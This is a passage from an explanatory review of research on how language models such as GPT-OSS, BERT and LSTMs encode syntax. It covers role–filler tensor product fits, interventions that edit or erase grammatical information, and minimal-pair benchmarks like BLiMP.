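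They replaced the vectors of all the words and symbols that varied between prompts, in all 25 layers, and left the instructions unchanged. In the most successful formula, each word's vector contains that word and every earlier one. Each role combines the position of the word being stored with the position of the word whose vector stores it. For the vector at *chased* in *The cat chased the mouse*, the two main role schemes look like this:

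| Word stored at *chased* | Word-order role | Structural role |
|---|---|---|
| The | none before it, two after | determiner of the subject, stored at the verb |
| cat | one before it, one after | subject noun, stored at the verb |
| chased | two before it, none after | verb, stored at the verb |

Structural roles gave the best results on all six tasks. With these roles, average accuracy was at most 2.36 percentage points below GPT-OSS's own, and the largest loss was in arithmetic. A structural formula in which each vector held only its own word did worse, so the vectors appear to combine information about several words.

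On the three language tasks, word-order roles did almost as well as structural roles. The structural scheme had more roles on these tasks (1,130 compared with 993 for passives and tense, and 1,283 compared with 1,038 for questions), which could explain its small lead. More roles are not always an advantage, since the structural scheme also did better on syllogisms, where it had fewer roles (1,772 compared with 1,956). Still, the accuracy scores alone are weak evidence that GPT-OSS uses syntactic positions in the language tasks.

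### Moving a word to another role

The edits provide stronger evidence. McCoy and colleagues tried 31 types of constituent surgery on GPT-OSS, with 100 examples of each. In 90.3% of cases on average, the model responded as if the input itself had changed. Some edits replaced a filler, such as a number in an arithmetic problem, and others changed a role. For example, after a role edit to its representation of *The economists stopped the polite tourists*, GPT-OSS gave the answer for *The polite economists stopped the tourists*.

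In the tense task, moving an adjective worked in 98.0% of cases, a relative clause in 95.8% and a prepositional phrase in 89.2%. Moving a relative clause could also require a verb to change from singular to plural, because the verb now had a different subject.

A complete edit changes many vectors, because each later word's vector also contains the edited word. When the team changed only that word's own vector, replacing fillers worked almost as well, but changing roles worked much less well. GPT-OSS therefore seems to store a word's identity mostly at its own position and to spread information about structure over several positions.

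An edit to a role might still work only by changing the word's place in the sequence. To test this, the team paired sentences in which the same linear move has different structural effects:

- *The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian* becomes *The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian*.
- *The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian* becomes *The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian*.

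In both pairs, *popular* moves from fifth to eighth place. In the first pair, it moves from a phrase inside the subject to the object, and in the second, from the object to a phrase inside the object. If only linear position mattered, the edit computed for one sentence should also work on the other.

| Modifier and task, after McCoy and colleagues (2026) | Edit for the same structure | Edit for the other structure |
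|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase, passive | 94–100% | 0–3% |
| Prepositional phrase, tense | 100% | 0–7% |
| Relative clause, passive | 99–100% | 0–53% |
| Relative clause, tense | 98–100% | 4–61% |

The edits are not interchangeable, so GPT-OSS's vectors must distinguish structural positions that have the same linear position. With relative clauses, an edit for the wrong structure sometimes worked in about half of cases, which suggests that the vectors also depend partly on linear position.

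The tense task is a less demanding test of agreement than it seems. To avoid ambiguous sentences, McCoy and colleagues always gave the noun in a prepositional phrase the same number as the noun before it. They included sentences like *The mouse by the cat moved* but none like *The mouse by the cats moved*, where agreeing with the nearest noun would give the wrong verb form.

### Pairs the formula has not seen

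A good fit doesn't guarantee that the network combines words and roles systematically. If every filler and every role in the formula has its own dimension, each pair occupies a separate cell of the matrix. The map *W* can then assign an arbitrary vector to each pair, which makes the formula a lookup table.

McCoy and colleagues therefore withheld some pairs when fitting the formula. For instance, they might fit it on sentences with *doctor* as an object but never as a subject, then use it to build the vector for a sentence with *doctor* as its subject. This can work only if the network represents *doctor* in much the same way in both roles, and represents the subject role in much the same way for different words.

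They compared the results with a generous baseline. Suppose a lookup table places all the familiar words correctly and also knows which *n* words are left over, but not where they belong. It has to distribute *n* words over *n* positions, and only one of the *n!* arrangements is right:

*baseline = 1/n!*

The baseline is 50% for two unseen pairs, 17% for three and 4% for four. With one unseen pair it is 100%, because only one word and one position remain, so the test is informative only with two or more.

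The team checked this reasoning on two artificial encoders, one that used tensor products and one that had an unrelated random vector for every letter in every position. DISCOVER fitted both when its training data included every letter-position pair. On pairs left out of training, it succeeded with the first encoder but failed completely with the second.

The formulas for the full-stop vectors performed well above the baseline in all seven language models, except in some of the first layers. The formulas for GPT-OSS also performed well above the baseline on every task except arithmetic. The full-stop results depended on a penalty that discourages the formula from using more dimensions than it needs. In preliminary tests on three models with five unseen pairs, accuracy was 0% without the penalty and 86% to 90% with it. Without the penalty, the fitting procedure apparently settled on something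 close to a lookup table, even though a systematic formula was available.

Only the formula lacked these pairs. The language models could have learned them in training, so the test doesn't show that a network can handle a word in a role where it has never seen that word. Networks often fail at this, and McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may produce systematic vectors only for combinations that occur in the training data. The test also used fixed sentence patterns, so each syntactic position always had the same place in the sequence. The test is evidence of systematic binding, but it can't show whether the roles are syntactic or just places in the sequence.

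### Why the two syntax results differ

Word-order roles clearly fit the vector at the full stop better, while structural roles have a small advantage in GPT-OSS and explain the results of the edits. One likely reason for the difference is that the experiments examined different vectors. The single vector at the end of a sentence may preserve word order, while the vectors at individual words hold most of the structure. This explanation fits the finding that changing a role requires edits at several positions. Structural probes, which have recovered trees from many models, also use the vectors of individual words.

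The tasks differed too. A model that has to turn a sentence into a passive needs to identify its subject and object, whereas the models in the full-stop experiment had no such task. In the 2018 experiments, changing the task alone changed which roles fitted best. The full-stop results also depended on a newly trained decoder, while GPT-OSS produced its own answers. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. A useful next step would be to compare the full stop with the individual words in the same model, with and without an instruction to rewrite the sentence.

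The result for the full stop may not apply to every vector that summarises a sentence. Soulos and colleagues mention an analysis of BERT by Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah, in which tree positions fitted the vector at the opening marker better than left-to-right or right-to-left positions did.

### How much the choice of roles matters

The experimenter is largely free to choose the roles, and a scheme can fit well even if it is richer than the one the network uses. For example, bidirectional roles can always imitate left-to-right roles, because the formula can give the same vector to all roles that differ only in their distance from the right. A good fit therefore shows that the scheme contains enough information, but the network may not represent all of it. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this and did not try to find the smallest scheme that works.

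Roles are also easier to choose for these sentences than for ordinary text. Small grammars generated the sentences from short word lists (80 nouns in the full-stop experiment), and the team wrote the rules that assign each word its role. Real sentences contain ambiguities, idioms and constructions that no prepared list covers, and different linguistic theories would assign them different roles. Learned roles would leave researchers less freedom in choosing them, but the 2026 study used only hand-made roles, and the earlier attempt to learn roles for real sentences was inconclusive.

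Even for very simple sentences, the formula doesn't capture everything in the vectors. Zhang and McCoy fitted subject, verb and object roles to sentences of the form *the actor will see the chef*. The formula explained over 90% of the variation in three models designed to produce sentence vectors, and over 60% in the vectors that three general language models produced for the full stop. The unexplained variation may matter little for identifying the words and their positions.

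A board game leaves much less choice about what the roles are. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, studied a transformer trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They treated the 64 squares as roles and the possible contents of a square (empty, the current player's piece or the opponent's) as fillers. Their probe identified the contents of the squares with 99% accuracy, using 57.5% as many parameters as separate linear probes for each square. When they changed the filler of a square inside the network, the network predicted the legal moves for the altered board with almost no errors. These results are independent support for role–filler structure in transformers.

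### Other ways to bind

Besides tensor products, cognitive scientists have designed several related binding schemes that multiply role and filler vectors in other ways and add the results. McCoy and colleagues point out that all the major ones are special cases of their formula, so a good fit can't show which scheme a network uses. It also doesn't show how the network produces its vectors, since most networks have no component that computes tensor products.

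In another account, a shared label links two words directly. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that when a context describes, for example, a green square and a blue circle, language models attach one "binding ID" vector to *green* and *square* and a different one to *blue* and *circle*. Interventions on these vectors supported the account in every sufficiently large model in the Pythia and LLaMA families. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that part of the binding information is the order in which the entities and attributes appear, and that changing it affects which attribute the model assigns to an entity.

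A label of this kind can work through addition alone because a transformer keeps a separate vector for each word. If we added all four words and both labels into one vector, the result would be the same for a blue square and a green circle as for a green square and a blue circle. The labels are thus an alternative way to link words at different positions, but they don't explain how a single vector, such as the one at the full stop, can preserve who did what to whom.

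*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) describes a different code in gated recurrent units (GRUs), relatives of the LSTM. When small GRUs had to repeat a sequence, they distinguished positions by the size of the vectors rather than their direction. Researchers found only this solution in networks with 48 or 64 hidden units, while networks with 128 or more learned a separate linear subspace for each position.

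Yet in the 2026 study, DISCOVER fitted GRUs with 64 hidden numbers almost perfectly on a copying task. The two findings may be compatible, because a role can be a single number. If the subject role is 1 and the object role is 0.1, and the number for cats comes first, *cats chase dogs* becomes (1, 0.1) and *dogs chase cats* becomes (0.1, 1). Each is a sum of fillers multiplied by roles, but the roles are not linearly independent, so linear unbinding fails. A nonlinear decoder could still find the subject by checking which animal has the larger number.

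## Changing representations to see whether grammar changes

When McCoy and colleagues edited GPT-OSS's internal representations to move an adjective to another role, the model usually answered as if the sentence itself had changed. Most interventions on grammar are simpler, and most concern agreement. After *The keys to the cabinet*, a network should prefer *are* to *is*, because the subject is *keys*. If the network relies on information in its hidden state that the subject is plural, changing that information should weaken or reverse the preference.

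### Three ways to intervene

Ablation switches off a component of the network. For example, an experimenter might set one unit (one of the numbers in the hidden state) to zero while the network reads *The keys to the cabinet*. If that unit keeps the information that *keys* is plural until the verb, the network should now assign a lower probability to *are* as the next word.

Erasure removes a direction, which is useful when number information lies across many units and no single one is essential. The experimenter trains a linear probe with weights *θ* to tell singular from plural, then removes the part of each hidden state *r* that lies along *θ*:

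*r′ = (I − θθᵀ / ‖θ‖²) r*

Here *I* is the identity matrix. Acevedo and colleagues removed their syntactic centroids with the same formula. Suppose the hidden state has two numbers, *θ* is (1, 1), and the state after *The keys to the cabinet* is (3, 1). The probe adds the two numbers and gets 4, which means plural. Erasure subtracts (2, 2) and leaves (1, −1), which adds up to zero. The difference between the two numbers is still 2, so whatever that difference encodes survives. A new probe can often find the same property along another direction, so the experimenter repeats the procedure until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label.

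Swapping replaces activity with activity from another sentence. Let *q* be the hidden state after *The key to the cabinet*. To swap only the part along *θ*, the experimenter computes

*r′ = r + ((q − r)·θ / ‖θ‖²) θ*

If *q* is (−2, −2), the new state is (3, 1) − (4, 4) = (−1, −3). Its numbers add up to −4, as they do for the singular sentence, and their difference is still 2. The network should now choose *is*. This prediction is more specific than erasure allows, because almost any damage can make a network less accurate, but a swap should produce the other sentence's answer.

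All three methods can put a network into a state that it never enters by itself. In the example, real sentences give a sum of 4 or −4, but erasure gives 0, which the later layers were not trained to handle. Errors after erasure may therefore be partly due to the unusual state. A swap uses a value from a real sentence, but the combination of that value with the rest of the vector may still be new.

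### Controlling units in a translation network

Early probing studies found grammar in translation encoders but did not test whether the decoder relied on it. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) tested this by changing individual units of the encoder. They trained three recurrent networks for each of five target languages, and three more to copy English. They then ranked the units by how closely their activity matched that of units in the other networks. Setting the top 50 of an English–Spanish encoder's 500 units to zero lowered translation quality by 15 to 20 BLEU points, while doing the same to the bottom 50 lowered it by only 2 to 3.

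To control the translation, Bau and colleagues looked for units that predicted the tense, number or gender of the translated word. Before the decoder ran, they set these units to values based on their average activity for each form, such as past and present. Changing a single unit turned the past tense into the present in 67% of cases and the present into the past in 49%. The best result for past to present lowered the BLEU score by about 2 points. In one French translation of *The committee supported the efforts of the authorities*, the past *a appuyé* became the present *appuie*.

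Number and gender were harder to change than tense, with success rates of 37% and 21% even when the researchers altered five units. Bau and colleagues suggest that these properties are distributed over more units. A failed edit is therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't use a property, since the experimenter may have altered too few of the units that encode it.

Changing a unit too much can ruin the translation. Researchers changed a number unit to make the Spanish translation of *The interested parties* singular. Moderate values gave the sensible *La parte interesada*, but more extreme values gave *Gran útil* ("great useful"), which is singular but no longer a translation of the phrase.

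### Number units in a language model

One language model relied on very few units to track subject number, at least in difficult sentences. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) switched off each of the 1,300 units of a two-layer LSTM in turn and measured how often the model still preferred the correct verb form. When the subject and an intervening noun differed in number, accuracy consistently fell to around chance for only two of the units switched off.

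| Sentence type, after Lakretz and colleagues | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy near the car greets | 99.2% | drop under 10 points | drop under 10 points |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | drop under 10 points | 54.2% |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | drop under 10 points |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | 78.3% | drop under 10 points |
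| Sentences from Wikipedia | 93.9% | 75.3% | drop under 10 points |

Unit 776 stores plural subjects and unit 988 singular ones. An LSTM unit has a memory value *C*, which it updates at each word:

*Cₜ = fₜ Cₜ₋₁ + iₜ C̃ₜ*

The forget gate *f* controls how much of the old value remains, and the input gate *i* controls how much of the new candidate *C̃* enters. For a unit to carry a number past an intervening noun, *f* must stay near 1 and *i* near 0 until the verb. Lakretz and colleagues found another unit, 1150, whose activity stays positive from the subject to its verb and then drops. Its connections push both number units' forget gates towards 1 and their input gates towards 0. It does the same when a relative clause with its own verb comes between the subject and the main verb, so it seems to follow the sentence's structure.

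The evidence for unit 1150 is less direct than for the two number units. Switching off a group of units that track tree depth, including 1150, impaired agreement across an intervening noun. But 1150 did not stand out when the team switched off units one at a time. Its role as a controller is inferred from its activity and connections.

The experiment also shows how backup components can hide the effect of an ablation. Ablating either number unit did almost no harm in simple sentences, because ten other units also carry number information, though only about the most recent noun. Ablating those ten together impaired agreement in these sentences significantly more than ablating random sets of ten units.

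The long-range units almost always stored the subject's number correctly, even when the network chose the wrong verb form. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that the short-range units may have interfered. The network would then resemble the invented network that stores the subject's number and the nearest noun's number separately, except that its output layer uses both. A probe that read the subject's number correctly from the long-range units would not predict the error.

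The choice of test sentences affects how important a unit appears. Unit 988 is essential for *The boy near the cars greets*, but removing it had little effect on the Wikipedia sentences. Lakretz and colleagues take this as a reason to use carefully constructed sentences, which show effects that are hidden in mixed text. The difference is also a reason not to assume that a unit found with one template has the same role in ordinary text.

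### Repairing agreement errors

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, had earlier studied when the same language model's agreement errors arise. They trained separate probes at each word between a subject and its verb. When the model later chose the wrong verb form, the probes were already less accurate at the subject, before any attractor had appeared.

The experimenters therefore intervened when the network reached the subject. They used a probe to predict whether the main verb would be singular or plural, then shifted the network's hidden state and memory slightly to bring this prediction closer to the correct answer. The network then read the rest of the sentence as usual. For *An official estimate issued in 2003*, it had slightly preferred *suggest*, but after the edit it clearly preferred *suggests*.

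Accuracy on agreement rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on real sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on versions with random words of the same grammatical form. The gain shows that the network uses information along the probe's directions, but not that the network itself got better at agreement, because the experimenters supplied the correct grammatical number. The edit had little effect on the network's other word predictions.

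The larger percentage gain, from 78.1% to 85.4%, comes from only 41 real sentences in the test set and amounts to three more correct answers. The 369 altered sentences provide better evidence, with 18 more correct answers.

### Erasing grammatical labels from BERT

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used repeated erasure to test whether BERT needs various grammatical labels to predict words. In the experiment below, BERT had to predict hidden words from their final-layer vectors, and it got about 57% right when the vectors were unchanged. To control for general damage, the team also removed the same number of random directions.

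| Property erased, after Elazar and colleagues | Probe accuracy before erasure | Directions removed | Words correct after erasure | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 71.2% | 820 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 78.3% | 675 | 6.0% | 24.7% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 84.4% | 240 | 33.3% | 54.6% |
| Name type (person, place and so on) | 90.7% | 95 | 48.4% | 56.9% |
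| Start of a phrase | 85.5% | 35 | 56.9% | 57.5% |
| End of a phrase | 83.2% | 52 | 56.2% | 57.3% |

The clearest result came from erasing information about 12 parts of speech, which did far more harm than random removal. The harm was greatest for grammatical words. Accuracy fell from 82% to 17% for determiners, but only from 43% to 34% for nouns. Without part-of-speech information, BERT often failed to predict a grammatical word where the sentence needed one. For example, it replaced words like *and*, *of* and *a* with words like *rotate*, *say* and *final*.

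A model may make little use of a property that probes can read from its representations. Probes identified phrase boundaries in BERT with about 85% accuracy, but erasing this information from the final layer lowered BERT's own accuracy by at most 1.5 points. Erasing it from middle layers did more harm, so BERT may still use phrase boundaries there.

The results for dependency labels provide almost no evidence about grammar. BERT's vectors have only 768 numbers, so removing 820 directions deletes everything, whether or not the directions are random. Elazar and colleagues also removed 738 directions in a version where BERT could see the words it had to output. Accuracy fell from 94.1% to 7.1%, and to 12.3% when they removed random directions instead. They conclude that dependency information matters for word prediction, but the difference is weak support because so little of the vector remained.

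They also checked for side effects by giving BERT the erased labels back and retraining its output layer. If the erasure had removed only those labels, performance should recover. Performance recovered fully for the 12 parts of speech but reached only 20.5% for dependency labels, which confirms that the erasure had removed much else in that case.

Later layers may rebuild information that was erased from an early layer. With the input words unmasked, the team erased the 12 parts of speech from each of BERT's first seven layers in turn, and probes on the following layers lost only 6 to 13 points. The erasure removes only what a linear probe can read, and the network can reconstruct the property from what remains. The output may therefore change little even if the network needs the information, because later layers have recovered it.

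More precise erasure reduces some of these problems. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared the original procedure with two newer ones. Random removal did more damage than targeted erasure in two of three cases with the original procedure, but never with the newer ones. Amnesic probing treats greater damage from random removal as a lack of evidence that the model uses the property, so an imprecise method can hide real use as well as exaggerate it.

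### Where BERT uses grammatical number

Word prediction depends on many kinds of information, so a change in overall accuracy is hard to attribute to one property. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) used a task that requires grammatical number, choosing between the singular and plural forms of a verb. They hid the verb in sentences from Wikipedia, erased number information from BERT's representation of either the subject or the hidden verb, and measured whether BERT still preferred the correct form.

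Erasing number at the subject reduced accuracy only when done in the first eight layers, and erasing it at the verb position reduced accuracy only when done in the last few. This is consistent with BERT passing the number from the subject to the verb in the layers between. In *The keys to the cabinet are*, the plural would matter at *keys* in the early layers and at the position of *are* in the late layers.

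BERT stores number differently at the subject and the verb. Lasri and colleagues found that erasing directions learned from verbs did not impair agreement when they did it at the subject, nor did erasing directions learned from nouns at the verb. Because these mismatched edits were harmless, it is also less likely that erasure impairs agreement merely through side effects.

They also trained a probe on nouns and verbs together. It predicted grammatical number almost perfectly for both, but erasing the directions it used had little effect at the hidden verb. A very accurate probe can therefore use directions that the network doesn't rely on for the task.

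The team removed attention connections to trace the transfer. Raganato and Tiedemann had found attention heads whose weights mark dependencies, but weights alone don't show that the network needs the connection. In BERT, blocking attention from the verb position to the subject in a single layer had practically no effect. Blocking it from layer 6 to layer 10 lowered accuracy by about 10 points. When no word could attend to the subject in layers 2 to 8, accuracy fell by up to 40 points.

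Most of the number information therefore seems to reach the verb through other words. For *The keys to the cabinet*, the vectors at *to*, *the* or *cabinet* might pick up the plural from *keys* and pass it to the verb position. Blocking the connections in any single layer had no effect, which also shows how easily one could miss a necessary function by removing components one at a time. The experiment blocked connections between positions, so it does not identify an individual attention head responsible for agreement.

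### Moving a verb into a relative clause

In the experiments on number, researchers change the same property that they then measure in the verb. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) instead changes information about structure and measures the effect on number. In *The skater the officers love is happy*, the main verb *is* stands outside the relative clause *the officers love* and agrees with *skater*. If BERT represented this verb as inside the clause, it should tend to predict *are*, which agrees with *officers*.

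The team trained linear classifiers to distinguish words inside relative clauses from words outside them. The classifiers defined eight directions in the vector space. The team then changed the hidden main verb's vector only along these directions, so that every classifier would place the verb inside the clause. They made the change four times as large as a simple reversal of sign, and got similar results with other sizes. All verbs in the classifiers' training sentences were in the past tense, where singular and plural usually look alike, so the edit was unlikely to change number information directly.

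In BERT-base, the edit that marked the verb as inside the clause raised the probability of the wrong verb form, initially 8%, by up to 14 points. The opposite edit lowered it by at most 2 points, but there was little room for improvement. In sentences where BERT had originally preferred the wrong form, the opposite edit lowered that form's probability by up to 16 points.

The edits made no significant difference when both nouns had the same number or when the sentence had no relative clause. This is strong evidence against general damage, which wouldn't be expected to cause errors only where the clause boundary determines the verb form. Edits along ten random sets of directions didn't produce this pattern.

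The effect appeared only in the middle layers, although probes could detect clause boundaries in every layer. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, but less well. Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that BERT represents relative clauses partly as a general category and partly as separate types. They point out that a negative result would be weaker evidence than a positive one, because the network's later layers are nonlinear and may transform an edited vector in ways that linear classifiers don't capture.

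### Swapping activity in larger models

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) extended the approach from single constructions to 29 grammatical tasks, using English sentences and Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Each task consists of pairs such as *The author near the senators* and *The authors near the senators*, where one change calls for a different next word. Both are grammatical and have the same attractor, *senators*.

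The team swapped activity along a single direction and measured how far this moved the model towards the other sentence's answer:

*effect = log [ (p(are) / p(is)) × (p′(is) / p′(are)) ]*

Here *p* is the probability before the swap and *p′* is the probability after it. If a model gives *are* nine times the probability of *is* before the swap, but only a quarter of the probability of *is* afterwards, the effect is log 36, or about 3.6. An effect of zero means that the swap did not change this ratio. For each layer, the team used the word position where the swap had the greatest effect.

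Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction to produce the other answer, so it may find one that changes the output but that the model does not normally use. Arora and colleagues tested for this by adapting Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. They replaced the two correct answers with arbitrary words, so that the swap had to make the model choose between *dog* and *give*.

| Direction used in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, after Arora and colleagues | Effect on grammar | Effect on grammar minus effect on arbitrary words |
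|---|---|---|
| Trained to change the output (DAS) | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference between the two averages | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Direction of greatest variation | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The direction trained by DAS has by far the largest effect, but most of that effect disappears after subtracting the control, which measures the effect on arbitrary words. The probe then scores higher than DAS. Its score rises because its effect on arbitrary words can be negative. DAS also found directions with an effect in a model that had not yet learned anything, so its raw scores are poor evidence of grammatical knowledge.

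Ordinary probes had no access to the model's output during training, yet the directions they found often influenced the model's choice in these tasks. Their effect of 3.42 multiplies the odds of the other answer by about 30.

Arora and colleagues also traced the information through a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. One example is a filler-gap dependency, in which a word at the front of a clause belongs to an empty position later in the sentence. In *My friend reported who the uncle forged the painting with the help of*, the filler is *who* and the gap comes after *of*, so the sentence can end there. With *that* in place of *who*, the sentence needs another word, such as *him*.

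The swaps showed that the information from *who* passes through several other words before it reaches *of*. The information that decides between *any* and *some* also takes an indirect route, as number does in BERT. *No athlete that loved the ministers has landed* can continue with *any*, but the same sentence with *The* instead of *No* can't. The effect of *No* appeared first at *that*, then at *has*, and in the later layers at *landed*.

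The directions were learned and tested on these sentences, which used the same templates with different words. The tests therefore show that a direction works for new words in the same construction. To find out whether a model processes two constructions the same way, researchers have to compare its mechanisms across them.

### Do different kinds of agreement share units?

A sentence like *These keys are* contains two kinds of agreement, since both *these* and *are* have to match *keys*. Reflexive pronouns also agree, as in *The girls insulted themselves*. Linguists group all three together, but a network could handle each one separately. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) compared the units involved in 67 English phenomena across seven language models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters.

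For every phenomenon, they had 1,000 minimal pairs, such as *The keys to the cabinet are* and *The keys to the cabinet is*. They recorded each unit's activity at the end of each sentence and selected the 1% of units whose activity was most clearly stronger for the grammatical sentences. When they selected units separately on two halves of the data, 63% to 95% of the selected units were the same, depending on the phenomenon, compared with 1% expected by chance.

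Switching off the selected units lowered accuracy on new pairs by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 points for random units. Setting the selected units to their average activity instead of zero also lowered accuracy more than changing random units did, so the effect doesn't depend on the unusual value of zero. The drop from switching off the selected units ranged from 20.9 points in Gemma to 0.8 in DeepSeek, so there is little evidence that these units matter in DeepSeek.

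The different kinds of agreement shared more units with one another than with other phenomena:

| Agreement type compared with | Average overlap of selected units |
|---|---|
| Other tests of the same type | 23% to 69% |
| Other types of agreement | 15% to 23% |
| Phenomena other than agreement | 6% to 8% |

No unit was among the top 1% for all 67 phenomena, and in many of the categories linguists use, the phenomena shared few top units. Kryvosheieva and colleagues therefore reject the idea of general-purpose syntax units, but they argue that agreement is a meaningful category for the models.

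Their control experiment weakens this conclusion somewhat. They replaced nouns or verbs in grammatical sentences with others of similar length and frequency, so that the sentences became odd in meaning but stayed grammatical. The units that responded to this change overlapped with the agreement units by 13%, which is close to the lowest overlap between types of agreement and higher than the overlap with other syntactic phenomena. Some of the shared units may therefore respond to unexpected words in general.

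The way the team selected the units also limits what the ablations show. The team compared activity after a correct verb with activity after an incorrect one, a method that can pick out units that respond to an error as well as units that carry the plural from *keys* to the verb beforehand. The ablations also tested each set of units on the phenomenon it was selected for. Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established how important the shared units are for agreement. A direct test would switch off the units selected for *The keys are* and check whether the model still distinguishes *these keys* from *this keys*.

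### Shared mechanisms beyond single units

Kryvosheieva and colleagues found no general syntax units. They contrast this conclusion with *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025), in which Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald used interventions whose results point to mechanisms that these constructions share. The two results are compatible, because a mechanism could serve a family of related constructions without serving all of syntax. The difference may also arise because structures that share few units can still share a direction, if that direction involves many units and none of them is among the top 1%.

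Sparse features are another alternative to single units. A second network learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of directions, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Kryvosheieva and colleagues cite *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), in which Marks and colleagues isolated circuits, small sets of connected components, that support subject–verb agreement. A circuit is easier to examine than a whole network, but one that supports agreement in one set of sentences may be incomplete if the model can reach the same answer in other ways, as the LSTM could for nearby subjects.

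Interventions can also test whether languages share a mechanism. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) report that large language models share representations of grammatical concepts across very different languages. The units selected by Kryvosheieva and colleagues also overlap across languages, though often only slightly. In Gemma, overlap with the English agreement units averaged 10% for Russian and 2% for Chinese. Among 57 languages, pairs with more similar syntax shared more units for subject–verb agreement.

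An experiment across two languages gives more direct evidence. Graichen and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Ferrando and Costa-jussà identified a mechanism for subject–verb agreement in the language model Gemma 2B. When they shifted the mechanism's activity on Spanish sentences towards its activity on English ones, the model changed the number of the Spanish verb. The model must therefore represent number similarly enough in the two languages for one to influence the other. The small overlap between English and Chinese units suggests that such an edit might work less well between less similar languages.

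## Does internal structure predict grammatical behaviour?

An intervention tests whether a network uses a particular piece of information in a particular kind of sentence, but not whether networks with more tree-like representations make fewer grammatical errors. To answer the second question, researchers need a measure of grammatical behaviour that doesn't depend on the network's internals.

### Testing models on minimal pairs

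Most studies use minimal pairs. They score each sentence by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to its words:

*log P(sentence) = Σ log p(word | earlier words)*

A model passes a minimal-pair item if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher score than the ungrammatical one. For example, *The keys to the cabinet are old* should score higher than *The keys to the cabinet is old*. For models such as BERT, researchers compute the score by hiding one word at a time and adding up the log probabilities of the hidden words. They compare two sentences because a single sentence's score also depends on length, word frequency and plausibility, which the sentences in a minimal pair mostly share.

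Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, tested recurrent networks on verbs from Wikipedia. They first trained a small LSTM to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural. It was wrong for 0.83% of verbs, but a version given only the common nouns was wrong for just 4.2%, so most sentences are easy. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, meaning that its number differed from the subject's, the error rate was about 6% for the full network and 46% for the nouns-only version.

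A similar LSTM trained only to predict the next word did much worse. It preferred the wrong verb form in 6.78% of all cases and scored below chance on the hardest ones. A far larger language model from Google was wrong in 28.5% of sentences with one attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that next-word prediction was not enough to teach a network subject-verb agreement.

In *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) largely overturned that conclusion. Their more carefully tuned LSTM language model did almost as well as the directly trained network on the same Wikipedia test. To prevent the model from relying on meaning, they also replaced the content words of real sentences with random words of the same grammatical form. For example, *It presents the case for marriage equality and states* became *It stays the shuttle for honesty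 insurance and finds*.

| Correct verb or adjective form, after Gulordava and colleagues | English | Hebrew | Italian | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, real sentences | 81.0% | 94.7% | 92.1% | 96.1% |
| LSTM, nonsense sentences | 74.1% | 80.8% | 85.5% | 88.8% |
| Model that uses only the previous four words, nonsense sentences | 43.4% | 61.7% | 52.8% | 56.8% |

Italian speakers scored 94.5% on the real sentences and 88.4% on the nonsense ones, only two or three points above the network. The English figure for real sentences is less reliable, since it comes from 41 sentences.

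### The BLiMP benchmark

Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *BLiMP*, extended the method to 67 types of grammatical contrast in English, with 1,000 sentence pairs for each. They generated the sentences from templates written by linguists. The table gives some of their results. In each example, the word after the slash makes the sentence ungrammatical.

| Phenomenon, after Warstadt and colleagues | Example | Four-word model | GPT-2 | People |
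|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive agreement | Many girls insulted themselves / herself | 47.9% | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| Subject–verb agreement | These casseroles disgust / disgusts Kayla | 60.3% | 89.0% | 90.9% |
| Argument structure | Rose wasn't disturbing / boasting Mark | 71.9% | 78.3% | 90.0% |
| Words like *ever* | The truck has clearly / ever tipped over | 45.5% | 78.9% | 88.1% |
| Quantifiers | No boy knew fewer than / at most six guys | 53.5% | 71.3% | 86.6% |
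| All 67 types | | 61.2% | 81.5% | 88.6% |

A model can pass an item for the wrong reason. *Numerous* is far more likely after *are* than after *is*, so a model might give *The cats are numerous* a higher total probability than *The cats is numerous* even if it gave *is* a higher probability than *are* after *The cats*. Comparing only the probabilities of the two verbs avoids this problem. Warstadt and colleagues found that the two methods gave similar results overall, though not for every contrast.

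They also warn that a good score doesn't necessarily mean a model has learned a rule. With question words like *what*, the models mostly detected when a required gap was missing, but failed to detect a gap that shouldn't be there.

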